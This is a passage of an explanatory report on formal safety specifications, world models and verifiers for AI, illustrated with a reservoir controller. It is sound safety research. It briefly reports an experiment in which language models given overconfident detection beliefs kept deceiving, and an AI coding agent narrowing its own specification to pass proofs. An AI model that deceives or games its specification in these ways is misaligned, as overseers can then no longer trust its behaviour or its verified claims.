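# Formal safety specifications for AI systems, and distributions over specifications

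## What a formal safety specification is

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviour or effects of an AI system are acceptable. Engineers write one so that a proof or a calculation can settle whether the system is safe. The practice comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs and machines. Designers of automatic controllers routinely specify a region that a drone or a robot must stay inside, then prove that the controller keeps it there. Safety is much harder to specify for systems with a wider range of tasks. People disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has been harmed, and whether a chatbot's advice turns out harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it.

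Suppose an AI system runs a reservoir above a small town, and every morning it sets the dam's gates for the coming day. The people downstream worry about flooded homes and, somewhat less, about flooded fields. They also need the river not to run dry. These concerns conflict. A nearly full reservoir protects against drought but leaves little room for storm water, and opening the gates early makes room but leaves low-lying farms wet for a week.

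The *state* is everything about the situation that matters on a given day: how much water is behind the dam, how fast the river is running, how wet the ground is, and whether there is water in the cellars. The AI system can't observe most of this directly and relies on gauges and a weather forecast, either of which may be wrong. Its *action* is the gate setting. Its *policy* is the rule that chooses the next gate setting from everything it has observed and done so far, possibly with some randomness. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as one possible year on the river, day by day. The same policy can produce an uneventful trajectory in a mild year and an alarming one in a wet year.

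Working out which trajectories a policy might lead to requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of what happens, or may happen, after each action. For the reservoir, it would take today's storage and gate setting and return the possible storage levels and river heights for tomorrow, usually with probabilities. The specification then picks out the acceptable results using *predicates*, which are terms such as "homes are flooded" that are true or false of each state. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves, bounds or estimates how far a policy meets a specification under a world model.

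### A guarantee and what it depends on

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known way of combining these pieces for AI. It is a position paper whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and it starts from the weakness of testing. The paper notes that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. It compares this with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

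"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes a scheme with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It calls a system "guaranteed safe" only if the system comes with a quantitative assurance built from all three. The specification should encode the risks that a society is prepared to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. It need not model the whole world, so a model of a reservoir can leave out the stock market.

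The specification includes a world model because, without one, an engineer can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, such as "the gates never open more than halfway while the river gauge reads above three metres." That may be a sensible rule, but the town cares about whether homes flood, which also depends on rain, river banks and drains. To prove that no home floods under a given gate controller, an engineer needs a mathematical account of how water gets from the dam to the houses.

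Verifiers differ in the strength of the guarantees they provide. The strongest is a formal proof that the policy meets the specification in every case the world model allows. Failing that, the verifier may give an upper bound on the *violation probability*, the chance that the policy breaks the specification, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. Strong guarantees begin only at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered. At level 9, the verifier gives a bound that is certain to be at or above the true violation probability. Even a neural network that nobody can interpret may have a guarantee, provided the verifier can bound the consequences of the network's outputs under the world model.

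Every such guarantee has the form "under this world model, this policy meets this specification to this degree", and a change to either the model or the specification can void it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for the dependence on the model. If the world model has at most probability ε of going wrong on any one step, a policy proved to meet its specification over *n* steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a reservoir with daily decisions and a one-in-a-thousand chance of model error per day, that lower bound is about 69 per cent over a year (0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69). Cutting the daily chance of error to one in ten thousand raises it to about 96 per cent. Even a flawless proof may therefore give only a weak guarantee if the model is mediocre and the guarantee has to hold for a long time.

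*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes a harsher version of this point. If the whole class of world models under consideration is wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic in reality, and the paper claims that the scheme has no mechanism for dealing with that. The logic is sound, but "no mechanism" goes too far. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for uncertainty inside the world model, monitoring during operation for signs that the model is inaccurate, and a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state when such signs appear. They also reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so that others can dispute them. These measures still don't cover an event that no modeller thought of and that gives no warning, such as a landslide into the reservoir on a clear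 night.

### Codes of conduct, test suites and reward functions

In work on language models, "safety specification" usually has a looser meaning. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes it as a set of explicit written rules, such as a ban on content that enables harm. These rules have to be interpreted case by case, and someone must translate them into mathematics before anything can be proved about them.

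A test suite is exact but covers only the cases it lists. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, counts tests as partial specifications and points out that a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input, whereas a proof covers all possible inputs.

A reward function, usually used to train a system by trial and error, scores what happens, and the system learns to get the highest total score it can. A specification sets a requirement that the system can meet completely, leaving nothing further to maximize. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore treat reward functions as a special case of specifications only when the score has an upper limit.

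### Meeting the specification and having the right one

Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking whether the system meets the specification, from *validation*, checking whether the specification is the right one. The difference is easy to overlook because a successful proof can make it seem that no more checking is needed.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a program for sorting a list. A verifier proves that the program meets the specification "the output is in increasing order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass too, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and verification will not add that requirement. The paper's benchmark includes 182 mismatched pairs of an English requirement and a formal contract, all in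 the programming language Dafny, and in every pair the code still passes verification. Amster and colleagues chose the pairs that way, so the figure shows only that verification can miss such faults entirely, not how often they occur in practice.

The danger grows when the same party writes the specification and the proof. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes how an AI agent that writes its own specification can restrict it to an easy case, prove that case, and leave out the requested behaviour. Similarly, the reservoir engineers could prove that no home floods in a model where it never rains for more than two days in a row. A subtler failure is to specify the wrong thing. Suppose the engineers prove that the river gauge at the bridge never reads above four metres. If water reaches the lower streets through an old storm drain when the gauge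 reads three and a half, cellars will flood even though the proof is correct.

There is no equivalent of a proof checker for validating a specification. According to Lahiri, only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because the user's intention exists only in the user's head. A system that manages a town's river has several thousand users, and they want different things from the river.

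### Doubt about the world and doubt about safety

The reservoir's designers are uncertain about some matters of fact, such as how much rain will fall in March and whether the old embankment will hold. Sometimes they can assign a probability, for example from fifty years of rainfall records. In other cases no single probability is defensible. For example, how much water the farmers will pump out of the river in a dry summer depends on what the farmers decide, and the designers have no accurate model of several hundred farmers. Uncertainty of this second kind is called *Knightian*. The modeller represents it as a set of possibilities with no probabilities over them, and the verifier then has to check the policy against every member of the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this treatment for human behaviour generally, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both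 accurate and open to inspection.

Even a perfect forecast would leave other questions open. Is a flooded field a harm if the farmer receives compensation? How low can the river fall before it counts as dry, and does that level change when fish are spawning? Is one flooded cellar worse than a hundred hectares of ruined wheat? These questions are about what safety requires, so they belong to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this uncertainty by allowing a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over specifications, in place of a single one.

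Treating uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about what safety requires as a single risk usually leads to bad engineering. Better hydrology can reduce uncertainty about the world, and designers can see this happening when their forecasts improve. Argument, consultation or evidence about what people value may reduce uncertainty about what safety requires, but designers who settle on the wrong answer won't find out from a failed forecast.

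### The narrower meaning of "safety property"

Computer scientists also use "safety" in a stricter sense, which goes back to an informal distinction Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a *liveness* property requires that some "good thing" eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, use a precise version, in which a trajectory that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Kupferman's 2014 survey, *Variations on Safety*, uses the term "bad prefix" for the part of the trajectory up to that point.

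"No home ever floods" is a safety property in this strict sense. Once the first home floods, the record up to that day is a bad prefix, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "After every drought the river eventually recovers" is a liveness property, because however long the river has been low, it might still recover. People prove a safety property by finding a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, whereas for a liveness property they have to show progress towards the good thing. Alpern and Schneider also proved that each property in the broad class they studied is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

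Many reasonable demands on an AI system are not safety properties in the strict sense. For example, "the chance that a home floods this century is below one in a hundred" is a property of the probability distribution over all trajectories, not of any single trajectory. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore use "safety" for the most important requirements of correct behaviour, whatever their logical type, and the rest of this report uses the word in that broad sense.

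### Where the problem stands

In May 2026 more than a hundred participants from thirteen countries, including researchers from leading AI companies, universities and government institutes, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In their account of how to build trustworthy systems, specification and validation come before design and verification. They warned that a small error in the specification can lead to unacceptable results, even with one person whose preferences are clear and fixed. They held that disagreement between people about how a system should behave has no solution as such, though there are accepted ways of handling it, such as voting. They also judged that methods for putting firm numbers on safety are not yet practical for the most capable general-purpose models.

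That verdict concerns general-purpose AI, and the participants set narrow systems aside. A reservoir controller is a narrow system, with one kind of action, well-studied physics and a short list of things that can go badly wrong. This makes it much more like the controllers for which engineers already routinely write specifications. Its designers still have to decide what to write down, so that a verifier can work with it and the townspeople would recognise it as what they meant. They also have to decide how the system should set the gates if the town council, the farmers and the river ecologists have each drafted a specification and nobody can show which draft is right.

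## Writing a safety property in mathematics

A verifier has to be able to compute with whatever the reservoir's designers write down. Dalrymple and colleagues give the required form in an appendix, and it is short enough to explain symbol by symbol.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

The definition starts from the set A of possible actions, the set S of possible states of the world, and the set O of possible observations. For the reservoir, the observations are the gauge readings and forecasts.

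A policy is a function

π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)

The star means "any number of times", so the input is a record of past observations and actions that ends with this morning's observation. Δ(A) is the set of all probability distributions over actions, so the policy returns a probability for each gate setting.

A world model is a function

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

The transition function takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. (𝒫 stands for the collection of all subsets.) If only rainfall is uncertain and the designers trust their records, the set contains one distribution. If they must also allow for the farmers' pumping, and they can't assign probabilities to the pumping rates (Knightian uncertainty), the set contains one distribution for each rate.

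A safety specification is a function

ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]

where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. It takes a whole policy and a whole world model, not a single trajectory, and returns one number. The definition leaves a good deal to the person who writes ψ. It names no starting state, and it leaves open whether a high number is good and how to get one number out of a set of distributions. The reservoir's engineers might let ψ be the probability that no home floods in the next 365 days, starting with a nearly full reservoir on 1 November, and take the lowest value over all the pumping rates. If a policy scores 0.99999 when the farmers pump heavily and 0.9999 when they don't pump at all, ψ is 0.9999.

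The last piece is the verifier,

V : Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1])

which returns a set of numbers, usually an interval that contains the true value of ψ. A verifier that can calculate ψ exactly returns a single number. One that can only prove a bound might return everything from 0.9999 to 1. (For verifiers whose estimates improve with computing time, Dalrymple and colleagues require each later set to contain the earlier ones. This looks like a slip, since an estimate that improves should narrow.)

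The system passes if the verifier's result lies within a permissible set chosen beforehand. If that set runs from 0.99999 to 1, a result of "between 0.9999 and 1" fails, even if the true score is 0.999995. A failure can therefore mean that the policy is unsafe or only that the verifier is too weak to show that it is safe.

### Why the score stops at 1

Because the score has an upper limit, a system can fully meet the specification, which reduces the pressure to optimise further. An instruction to make floods as small as possible has no such limit. After the controller has kept the water out of every house, it can still improve its result by draining the reservoir further, and the town loses its drinking water so that the flood is a few centimetres lower.

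A probability can't exceed 1, but that limit alone doesn't remove the pressure to keep raising it. The probability can still rise from 0.99999 to 0.999999, and a system trained to maximise it would keep draining the reservoir for ever smaller gains. The permissible set does more to remove this pressure, because all scores inside it count equally as passes. However, a controller that must also deliver as much water as it can will tend to use up whatever risk the specification permits, so the town should expect roughly the permitted risk, not a level comfortably below it.

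### Always, eventually and until

The simplest properties concern a single trajectory, and engineers usually write them in *linear temporal logic* (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trajectory. It combines predicates with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if… then" (→), and with operators for time, chiefly "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). Three formulas for the reservoir might be:

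□ ¬flooded

□ (dry → ◇ recovered)

¬wide U warned

The first two are the earlier safety and liveness examples, that no home ever floods and that the river recovers after every drought. The third is meant to keep the gates from opening wide until the sirens have sounded.

The second and third formulas are faulty. A river that recovers after two hundred years satisfies the second, so engineers add a deadline, such as ◇≤30 for "within thirty days". The third uses the standard "until", which requires the second event to happen eventually, so a long mild spell in which nobody needs the sirens would break the rule. The engineers need a weaker "until" that allows the sirens never to sound.

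### Probability bounds

No controller can promise that homes never flood, because there is always a storm large enough. The designers can limit the probability instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both aims under "guaranteed safety by design": systems that are guaranteed to meet their specification, and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. The usual language for the second aim is *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which adds an operator P for probability. The town's main requirement becomes

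P≤0.00001 (◇≤365 flooded)

or, in words, the chance that homes flood within 365 days is at most 1 in 100,000.

PCTL formulas can contain other PCTL formulas, which makes it possible to limit the danger on each day as well as over the year:

P≥0.999 (□≤365 P≤0.01 (◇≤7 flooded))

This property requires that, with probability 0.999, the chance of a flood within the coming week stays at or below 1 per cent on every day of the year. It restrains a controller that runs the reservoir dangerously full for a few weeks and usually avoids a flood.

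A probability that the verifier estimates from samples is uncertain. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, therefore include two numbers in the requirement, the probability with which the property must hold and the confidence the engineers must have that it holds with that probability. Their verifier runs the policy many times in a simulator and counts how many runs satisfy the property and how many violate it. It starts by treating every possible satisfaction probability as equally likely and updates after each run. It stops once the results show, with enough confidence, whether the policy meets the requirement.

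By their formula, the reservoir engineers would need about 300,000 simulated years without a flood to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of a flood is below 1 in 100,000. If the sample contained one flood, they would need about 474,000 years. A computer can simulate that many, but the confidence applies only to the simulated river.

### Properties that compare trajectories

Some requirements can't be broken by any single trajectory. Suppose the town insists that the controller treat landowners alike: if two years are identical in rain, storage and everything else except who owns the fields downstream, the gate settings must be identical too. For a controller that never randomises, this reads

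for all trajectories x and y: if x and y differ only in who owns the fields, then x and y have the same gate settings

One year's records can never show a violation, because the violation is the difference between two years. Computer scientists use the word *hyperproperty* for a requirement on a set of trajectories taken together. Privacy and fairness requirements often have this form.

Counterfactual properties also compare two trajectories, but one of them never happens. A town that has always had floods might not blame the controller for all of them. It might ask only that no home floods that would have stayed dry under the old operating rule:

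□ ¬(flooded ∧ ¬flooded[old rule])

The expression in square brackets means "in the same year, with the same rain, had the gates followed the old rule". Definitions of harm are generally counterfactual in this way.

Such a formula requires more from the world model than probabilities. Suppose the model gives a 1 per cent chance of a flood under both the new controller and the old rule. The same storms may cause the flood under either one, so that the controller makes nobody worse off, or the controller may save one street and flood another. The percentages are the same either way. To tell which is happening, the designers have to build the model so that they can hold the rain fixed, change only the gates and simulate the same year again.

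### What a reward function cannot express

A standard reward function assigns a number to each state and action, regardless of what happened earlier, and later numbers count slightly less towards the total. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that many ordinary requirements can't be expressed in this form.

They ask whether a reward function can put all policies in the right order, not only whether one can make the right policy optimal. Some reward function can nearly always do the latter, because any policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises is optimal for some reward function. They use the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly.

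Many public bodies would recognise the rule of staying within a safety limit and, subject to that, doing as well as possible. The town decides that homes may flood on at most five days per century. If two plans both exceed the limit, it prefers the one with fewer flooded days, and if both are within the limit, it prefers the one that delivers more water. The engineers propose four plans.

| Plan | Expected flooded days per century | Water delivered per year (million cubic metres) |
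|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 |
| B | 2 | 40 |
| C | 14 | 50 |
| D | 12 | 40 |

A and B are both within the limit, so the town prefers A, which delivers more water. C and D are both over it, so the town prefers D, which floods fewer homes. No reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for each flooded day and adds a fixed bonus for each cubic metre of water can reproduce this ranking. Moving from B to A adds two flooded days and ten million cubic metres a year, and so does moving from D to C. Both moves therefore change the reward by the same amount, so if it ranks A above B, it must also rank C above D.

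A different reward function would not help either. Skalse and Abate proved that if any reward function reproduces a ranking built from several such totals, a weighted sum of those totals does too. They also showed that no weighted sum reproduces the ranking "meet the threshold, then maximise", except in trivial cases, such as when every policy is already within the limit.

They found the same difficulty with attitudes to risk. The town may regard twenty flooded days in a decade as more than twice as bad as ten. No reward function of the standard form can express that, because today's reward can't depend on how many floods have already happened. (The proof assumes that future rewards are not discounted extremely steeply, and it covers every conceivable trajectory, including ones a particular river could never produce.) A designer can get around this by adding a flood counter to the state,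 but that changes the problem the system has to solve.

Other requirements concern what must remain possible. "The operators must always be able to bring the reservoir down to its winter level within ten days" doesn't require them ever to do so. For any one dam, engineers could work out which states allow this and penalise the others. But Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward function captures a requirement of this kind in every environment. If a landslide blocks the spillway, the old list of penalised states is wrong, though the original requirement is still what the town intended.

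*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares seventeen ways of stating an objective, pair by pair. One of its results applies directly to the town's main requirement. Requiring a probability to be above some threshold, with no preference among higher values, is not equivalent to maximising the expected value of any function of trajectories. To favour dry years, the function must give them higher scores than other years, and the system can then increase the expected value by making dry years ever more likely.

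Subramani and colleagues proved that linear temporal logic (LTL) and standard rewards can each express rankings that the other can't. Suppose one controller never opens the gates by mistake, and another has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so each day. Over unlimited time the second is certain to make the mistake, so the LTL formula "always no mistake" has probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A discounted reward barely separates the two. But an LTL formula is only ever true or false, so it can't rank a year with no flooded homes above a year with one, and a year with one above a year with fifty.

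By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, anyone whose preferences obey four axioms of rational choice acts as if maximising the expected value of some function of outcomes. A rule that no such function can express must therefore break an axiom, and Subramani and colleagues ask whether objectives like these are unreasonable. The town's limit is odd as a preference, since 5.1 flooded days are not much worse than 5. But a legal limit is meant to settle in advance what the engineers have to prove and when the council can refuse permission, rather than to describe anyone's preferences. A sharp line is useful for that purpose.

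Standard rewards are also still a practical way to find a policy that meets a limit. Belzner and Wirsing train with a weighted combination of reward and violations. They put more weight on violations while confidence that the policy meets the safety requirement is low, and more on reward once it is high. They say the main difficulty is choosing the weight. Their method worked on two simulated test problems. The specification stays outside the reward, and a separate verifier checks the finished policy against it.

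Because ψ can be any function from policies and world models to numbers between 0 and 1, it can express temporal formulas, probability bounds and bounded rewards. A designer may still want more than one ψ. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a prioritized set of rules, each written in whatever mathematical form suits it, plus a smaller core specification for a backup system. Subramani and colleagues proved that some strict orders of priority can't be represented by a single real-valued score. If the town wants homes to take absolute priority over fields, and fields over river flow, it is simpler to give each rule its own score and pass mark.

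### Where the permitted number comes from

The 1 in 100,000 has to come from the risks that society accepts, not from mathematics. One way to state those risks is a *societal risk curve*, which gives the highest acceptable yearly frequency for accidents of each size. The reservoir's curve might allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that any home floods and 1 in 10 million that a hundred or more do. A specification can include the curve as a list of PCTL bounds, one for each size. Dalrymple and colleagues give no figures, and the ones used here are only illustrations.

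"At most 1 in 100,000 that any home floods" and "at most 1 in 100,000 for each home" sound alike, but the second is a looser limit. In a town with 2,000 homes, it could allow a yearly chance of up to 2 per cent that some home floods, if each would flood in a different storm. The council has to say which limit it meant.

Evidence that a system meets a numerical safety threshold is also easy to overrate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. If each mile is treated as a trial, Belzner and Wirsing's updating method gives that conclusion a probability of about 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about three million miles without an intervention. Conditions may also change. Dalrymple and colleagues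 note that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

### How model error uses up the allowance

A permitted risk of 1 in 100,000 leaves very little room for mistakes in the world model. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, with ε the chance of model error per step and n the number of steps, shows how little. A controller that adjusts the gates every five minutes takes 100,000 steps in 347 days. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of error on each step, the bound is

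(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

So even if the verifier proves that no home floods in the model, the guarantee for the real river is only about 90 per cent. The remaining 9.5 per cent is more than nine thousand times the risk the town agreed to.

The bound can also be used to work out how accurate the model must be. With one decision a day, keeping the yearly chance of model error below 1 in 100,000 requires an ε of about 1 in 36.5 million, or one day with a model error in 100,000 years. No river has records that could establish this directly, so the designers would have to argue for it from physics and deliberately cautious assumptions.

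The calculation is pessimistic because it counts every model error, and many are harmless. If the designers have built the model to overestimate floods, only the errors that underestimate them need to count towards ε. The calculation may also be optimistic, because designers are likely to estimate ε from how well the model forecasts on ordinary days. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, since errors in observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated. A river model that is excellent on 364 days of the year and wrong on the day of a great storm still has a good average score. A system that optimises hard may also steer towards situations in which its model is wrong.

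### Does checking a fixed policy ignore learning?

*Epistemic Traps* (Section 7) objects that the definition is "essentially static" because the verifier checks one policy against one world model, but an AI system that keeps learning may later settle into bad behaviour that the check never covered.

The paper's main example is an agent that can act honestly for a payoff of 10 or try to deceive. Deception yields 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is detected, so it is worth trying only if the chance of detection is below 45 per cent. The agent learns from experience, but only within a fixed range of beliefs about that chance. If the range stops at 10 per cent, the agent will keep deceiving however often it is caught. The researchers tested this on six families of language models, using instructions to simulate each range of beliefs and showing the model its last ten results. Models given the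 overconfident instructions deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Because the instructions supplied the fixed belief, the experiment is better evidence that this pattern persists than that systems develop it unprompted.

The definition of a policy already answers much of the objection. The input to π is the entire history of observations and actions. Suppose a learning controller starts with settings θ, revises them each evening by a rule U, and chooses the next gate setting from the revised settings by a rule f. Then

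π(history) = f(U(θ, history))

which is one fixed function of the history. What the verifier holds fixed is the way the controller learns, and its behaviour may change every day. The language models in the experiment fit this description exactly. The researchers didn't alter the models' internal parameters between rounds, and all the learning came from the record of past results in the prompt. A verifier that checked such a model over fifty rounds would be checking the trap along with everything else.

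The paper also argues that a verifier could approve a deceptive policy as "optimal" when the agent underestimates the risk of detection. This confuses the agent's beliefs with the world model in the definition, which belongs to the people doing the checking. The verifier also doesn't check whether the policy is optimal. If the specification is "never deceive", the policy fails whatever the agent believes about getting caught. Errors in the checkers' own world model are a real problem, but they have nothing to do with learning.

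*Epistemic Traps* defines a system as safe if none of the behaviours it could settle into in the long run is unsafe. The paper presents this as a strictly stronger condition, but a controller that floods the town three times while learning and then behaves perfectly could satisfy it and still fail "always no flood". Its advantage is that it covers the indefinite future, unlike a 365-day guarantee.

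The part of the objection that still holds is mostly practical. The formula for π includes only learning that follows a known rule from the controller's own history. If engineers retrain the controller on data from another river, or replace it with a newer version, they have a new policy and need a new proof. Proving something about every history a learner might encounter is also far harder than proving it about a controller that never changes. Many methods don't attempt it. Belzner and Wirsing, for example, note that the basic training procedure they build on ensures safety only after it has converged, not during learning. Unsafe behavior during learning does no harm in a simulator, but it would on a real river.

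One response is to continue the checking while the system runs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act, while building a simplified symbolic version of it for a verifier to use. This is a research programme that draws on partial results, such as models learned with a measurable error. For the reservoir, the cautious course available now is to train the controller in simulation, freeze it, verify it, and repeat the verification whenever anyone changes it.

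## Tying the terms of a specification to the world

The town's main requirement, P≤0.00001 (◇≤365 flooded), contains one word about the town, "flooded", which the logic does not define. The designers have to supply a *labelling rule*, which takes a state and returns true or false for each predicate. The verifier applies this rule to the states of the world model, so its proof is about the states the rule marks as flooded and does not cover any kind of flood the rule misses.

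### Sensors, definitions and trained labels

The simplest rule is a threshold on a sensor reading, such as counting "flooded" as true when the gauge at the bridge reads above three and a half metres. Anyone can check this rule by reading it, but it works only while the gauge reading rises with the water in people's houses. A log jam can raise the river in the upper town and lower it at the bridge, silt can block the gauge's intake, and a new embankment can change which streets flood at a given reading. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), an outline of how to engineer systems with learned parts, mentions problems with other sensors, including lens flare that distorts a camera image and manhole covers that produce false radar reflections. Deliberate tampering is easier to deal with. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase their private keys when someone interferes with them, so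 that nobody can pass off a forged reading as genuine, though this doesn't help when a genuine reading comes from a gauge in the wrong place.

The designers can instead write a definition over a detailed state:

flooded(s) = there is a home h where the water level in state s is above h's lowest floor

The predicate takes the whole state as input and compares the water level with the floor height at each home. In a town of 2,000 homes, this takes a survey of 2,000 floors and a world model that computes water levels street by street. Engineers can review the definition line by line, and residents can object to it. The definition usually fails by omission. The surveyors may measure ground floors and forget cellars, or the list may lack houses built since the survey. The definition can use only what the state contains, so if the model tracks the river but not the drains, no wording will capture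 a cellar that fills from below. Operators also need sensors to tell whether the predicate is true on a particular day, because the controller can't observe the water level at every front door.

When a term is hard to define, designers can train a neural network on labelled examples and use its output as a predicate in the formula. The network takes a state, or a picture of one, and outputs a label, often by comparing a score with a threshold the designers chose. Rueß and Burton point out that for a learned component the training examples are the specification, and that the trained network may not reproduce even those. The network can also go wrong in conditions unlike the examples, or when an input changes too little for a person to notice. Engineers can sometimes rule out this last fault by showing that the network is *ε-resilient* at an input x, meaning that it gives the same output for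 every input within a distance ε of x. But a resilient network can still be wrong, since one that labels every state "dry" is resilient at every input, for any ε.

### A correct proof and flooded homes

Suppose the reservoir's designers have no survey of floor heights, so they train a network on the town's records. The network takes a map of water depth, snow and ground temperature and outputs "homes flooded" or "homes dry". The training labels come from insurance claims. In past winters, when snow melted quickly over frozen ground, water entered the lower streets and pipes burst in the same week, and the insurer filed all the claims under frost damage. The records show water in the streets but no flood claims, so the network learns to output "homes dry" for shallow water during a thaw.

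The controller they want to verify keeps the reservoir nearly full in late winter. The world model is accurate, and it gives these figures for a single year:

| Kind of flood | Chance that homes flood | Share the network labels "flooded" | Chance the verifier counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.000004 | all | 0.000004 |
| Thaw | 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000002 |
| Either | 0.002004 | | 0.000006 |

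The verifier passes the controller because 0.000006 is below the limit of 0.00001. But the chance that water enters somebody's home is about 1 in 500 a year, 200 times the limit. Testing the network on records held back from training would not reveal the fault, because their labels come from the same insurer.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation that if two detectors fail independently, each with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². Two networks trained on the same insurance claims would miss the same thaw, but a network and a hand-written definition might disagree about it, and someone would then at least inspect a cellar.

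### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The reservoir examples are illustrations.

| Level | What serves as the specification | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The town installs the controller and waits |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of human judges | A panel watches simulated years and rates them |
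| 2 | Natural-language text that a black-box AI system interprets | A language model reads "do not put residents at risk" and approves or rejects each gate setting |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | "Storage never exceeds 60 million cubic metres" |
| 4 | A logical formula with neural networks for some of its terms | The 1-in-100,000 limit, with the network's label for "flooded" |
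| 5 | Parts that an AI system writes and people audit | An AI system drafts a flooding definition for each home, and surveyors check every one |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties, at great effort | Every way the gates can injure people or damage property or the river |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | A formula that also settles whether the valley should have a dam |

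The scale assumes that each approach succeeds and leaves out how likely that is, so a level 6 specification with a gap in it may protect the town less than a sound level 3 one. Levels 2 and 4 both rely on a model that nobody can fully inspect, but level 2 leaves more to it. At level 4, the specification states the "always", the deadline and the probability explicitly, and the network only classifies states as flooded or not. At level 2, the model interprets the entire sentence, including how much risk is too much and whether someone camping on holiday counts as a resident.

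### Rules in plain language

Developers of language models mostly work at level 2. They write rules of conduct, train a model on answers that follow them, and then reward it when its answers pass a check against the rules, often done by another model. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* reports that harmful answers became less frequent at each stage of such training. But training did not reliably improve the models' ability to judge whether answers complied with the rules. One model got steadily worse, and another stayed close to random guessing. The correct verdicts came from a separate AI safety filter, so the experiment measures agreement with that filter. The researchers then trained models to criticise their own answers against the rules, using critiques by a stronger model as examples, and those models resisted unfamiliar attacks better.

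Even strong models apply the same rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice, and collected answers from twelve leading models. Three models from different companies then judged whether answers from OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the long public document that sets out how those models should behave. Each judge received the full document, a request and an answer, and had to classify the answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

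Any two of these judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.42. The failure rate therefore depended on how many judges had to object. Among the requests on which OpenAI's own models differed most, all five models failed the check on 9.7 per cent when two of the three judges had to object, and on 49.4 per cent when one objection was enough.

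Zhang and colleagues built the requests to be difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher, and newer models may do better. But they trace much of the disagreement to the document, where some principles contradict each other and some wording has more than one reasonable reading. A more capable judge would still have to choose between contradictory principles. If the score can change because a different judge read the sentence, a verifier can't use it to support a limit of 1 in 100,000.

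*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two legal methods for handling ambiguous rules. One tells the model which strategy of interpretation to follow, as the canons of statutory interpretation do for judges. The other rewrites the rules repeatedly until models apply them more consistently, much as an agency or legislature revises a regulation. Both showed initial promise in narrowing the range of interpretations. Consistency is useful, but it would not have helped with the insurance claims, which the insurer filed the same wrong way every time.

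### Specifying the whole system

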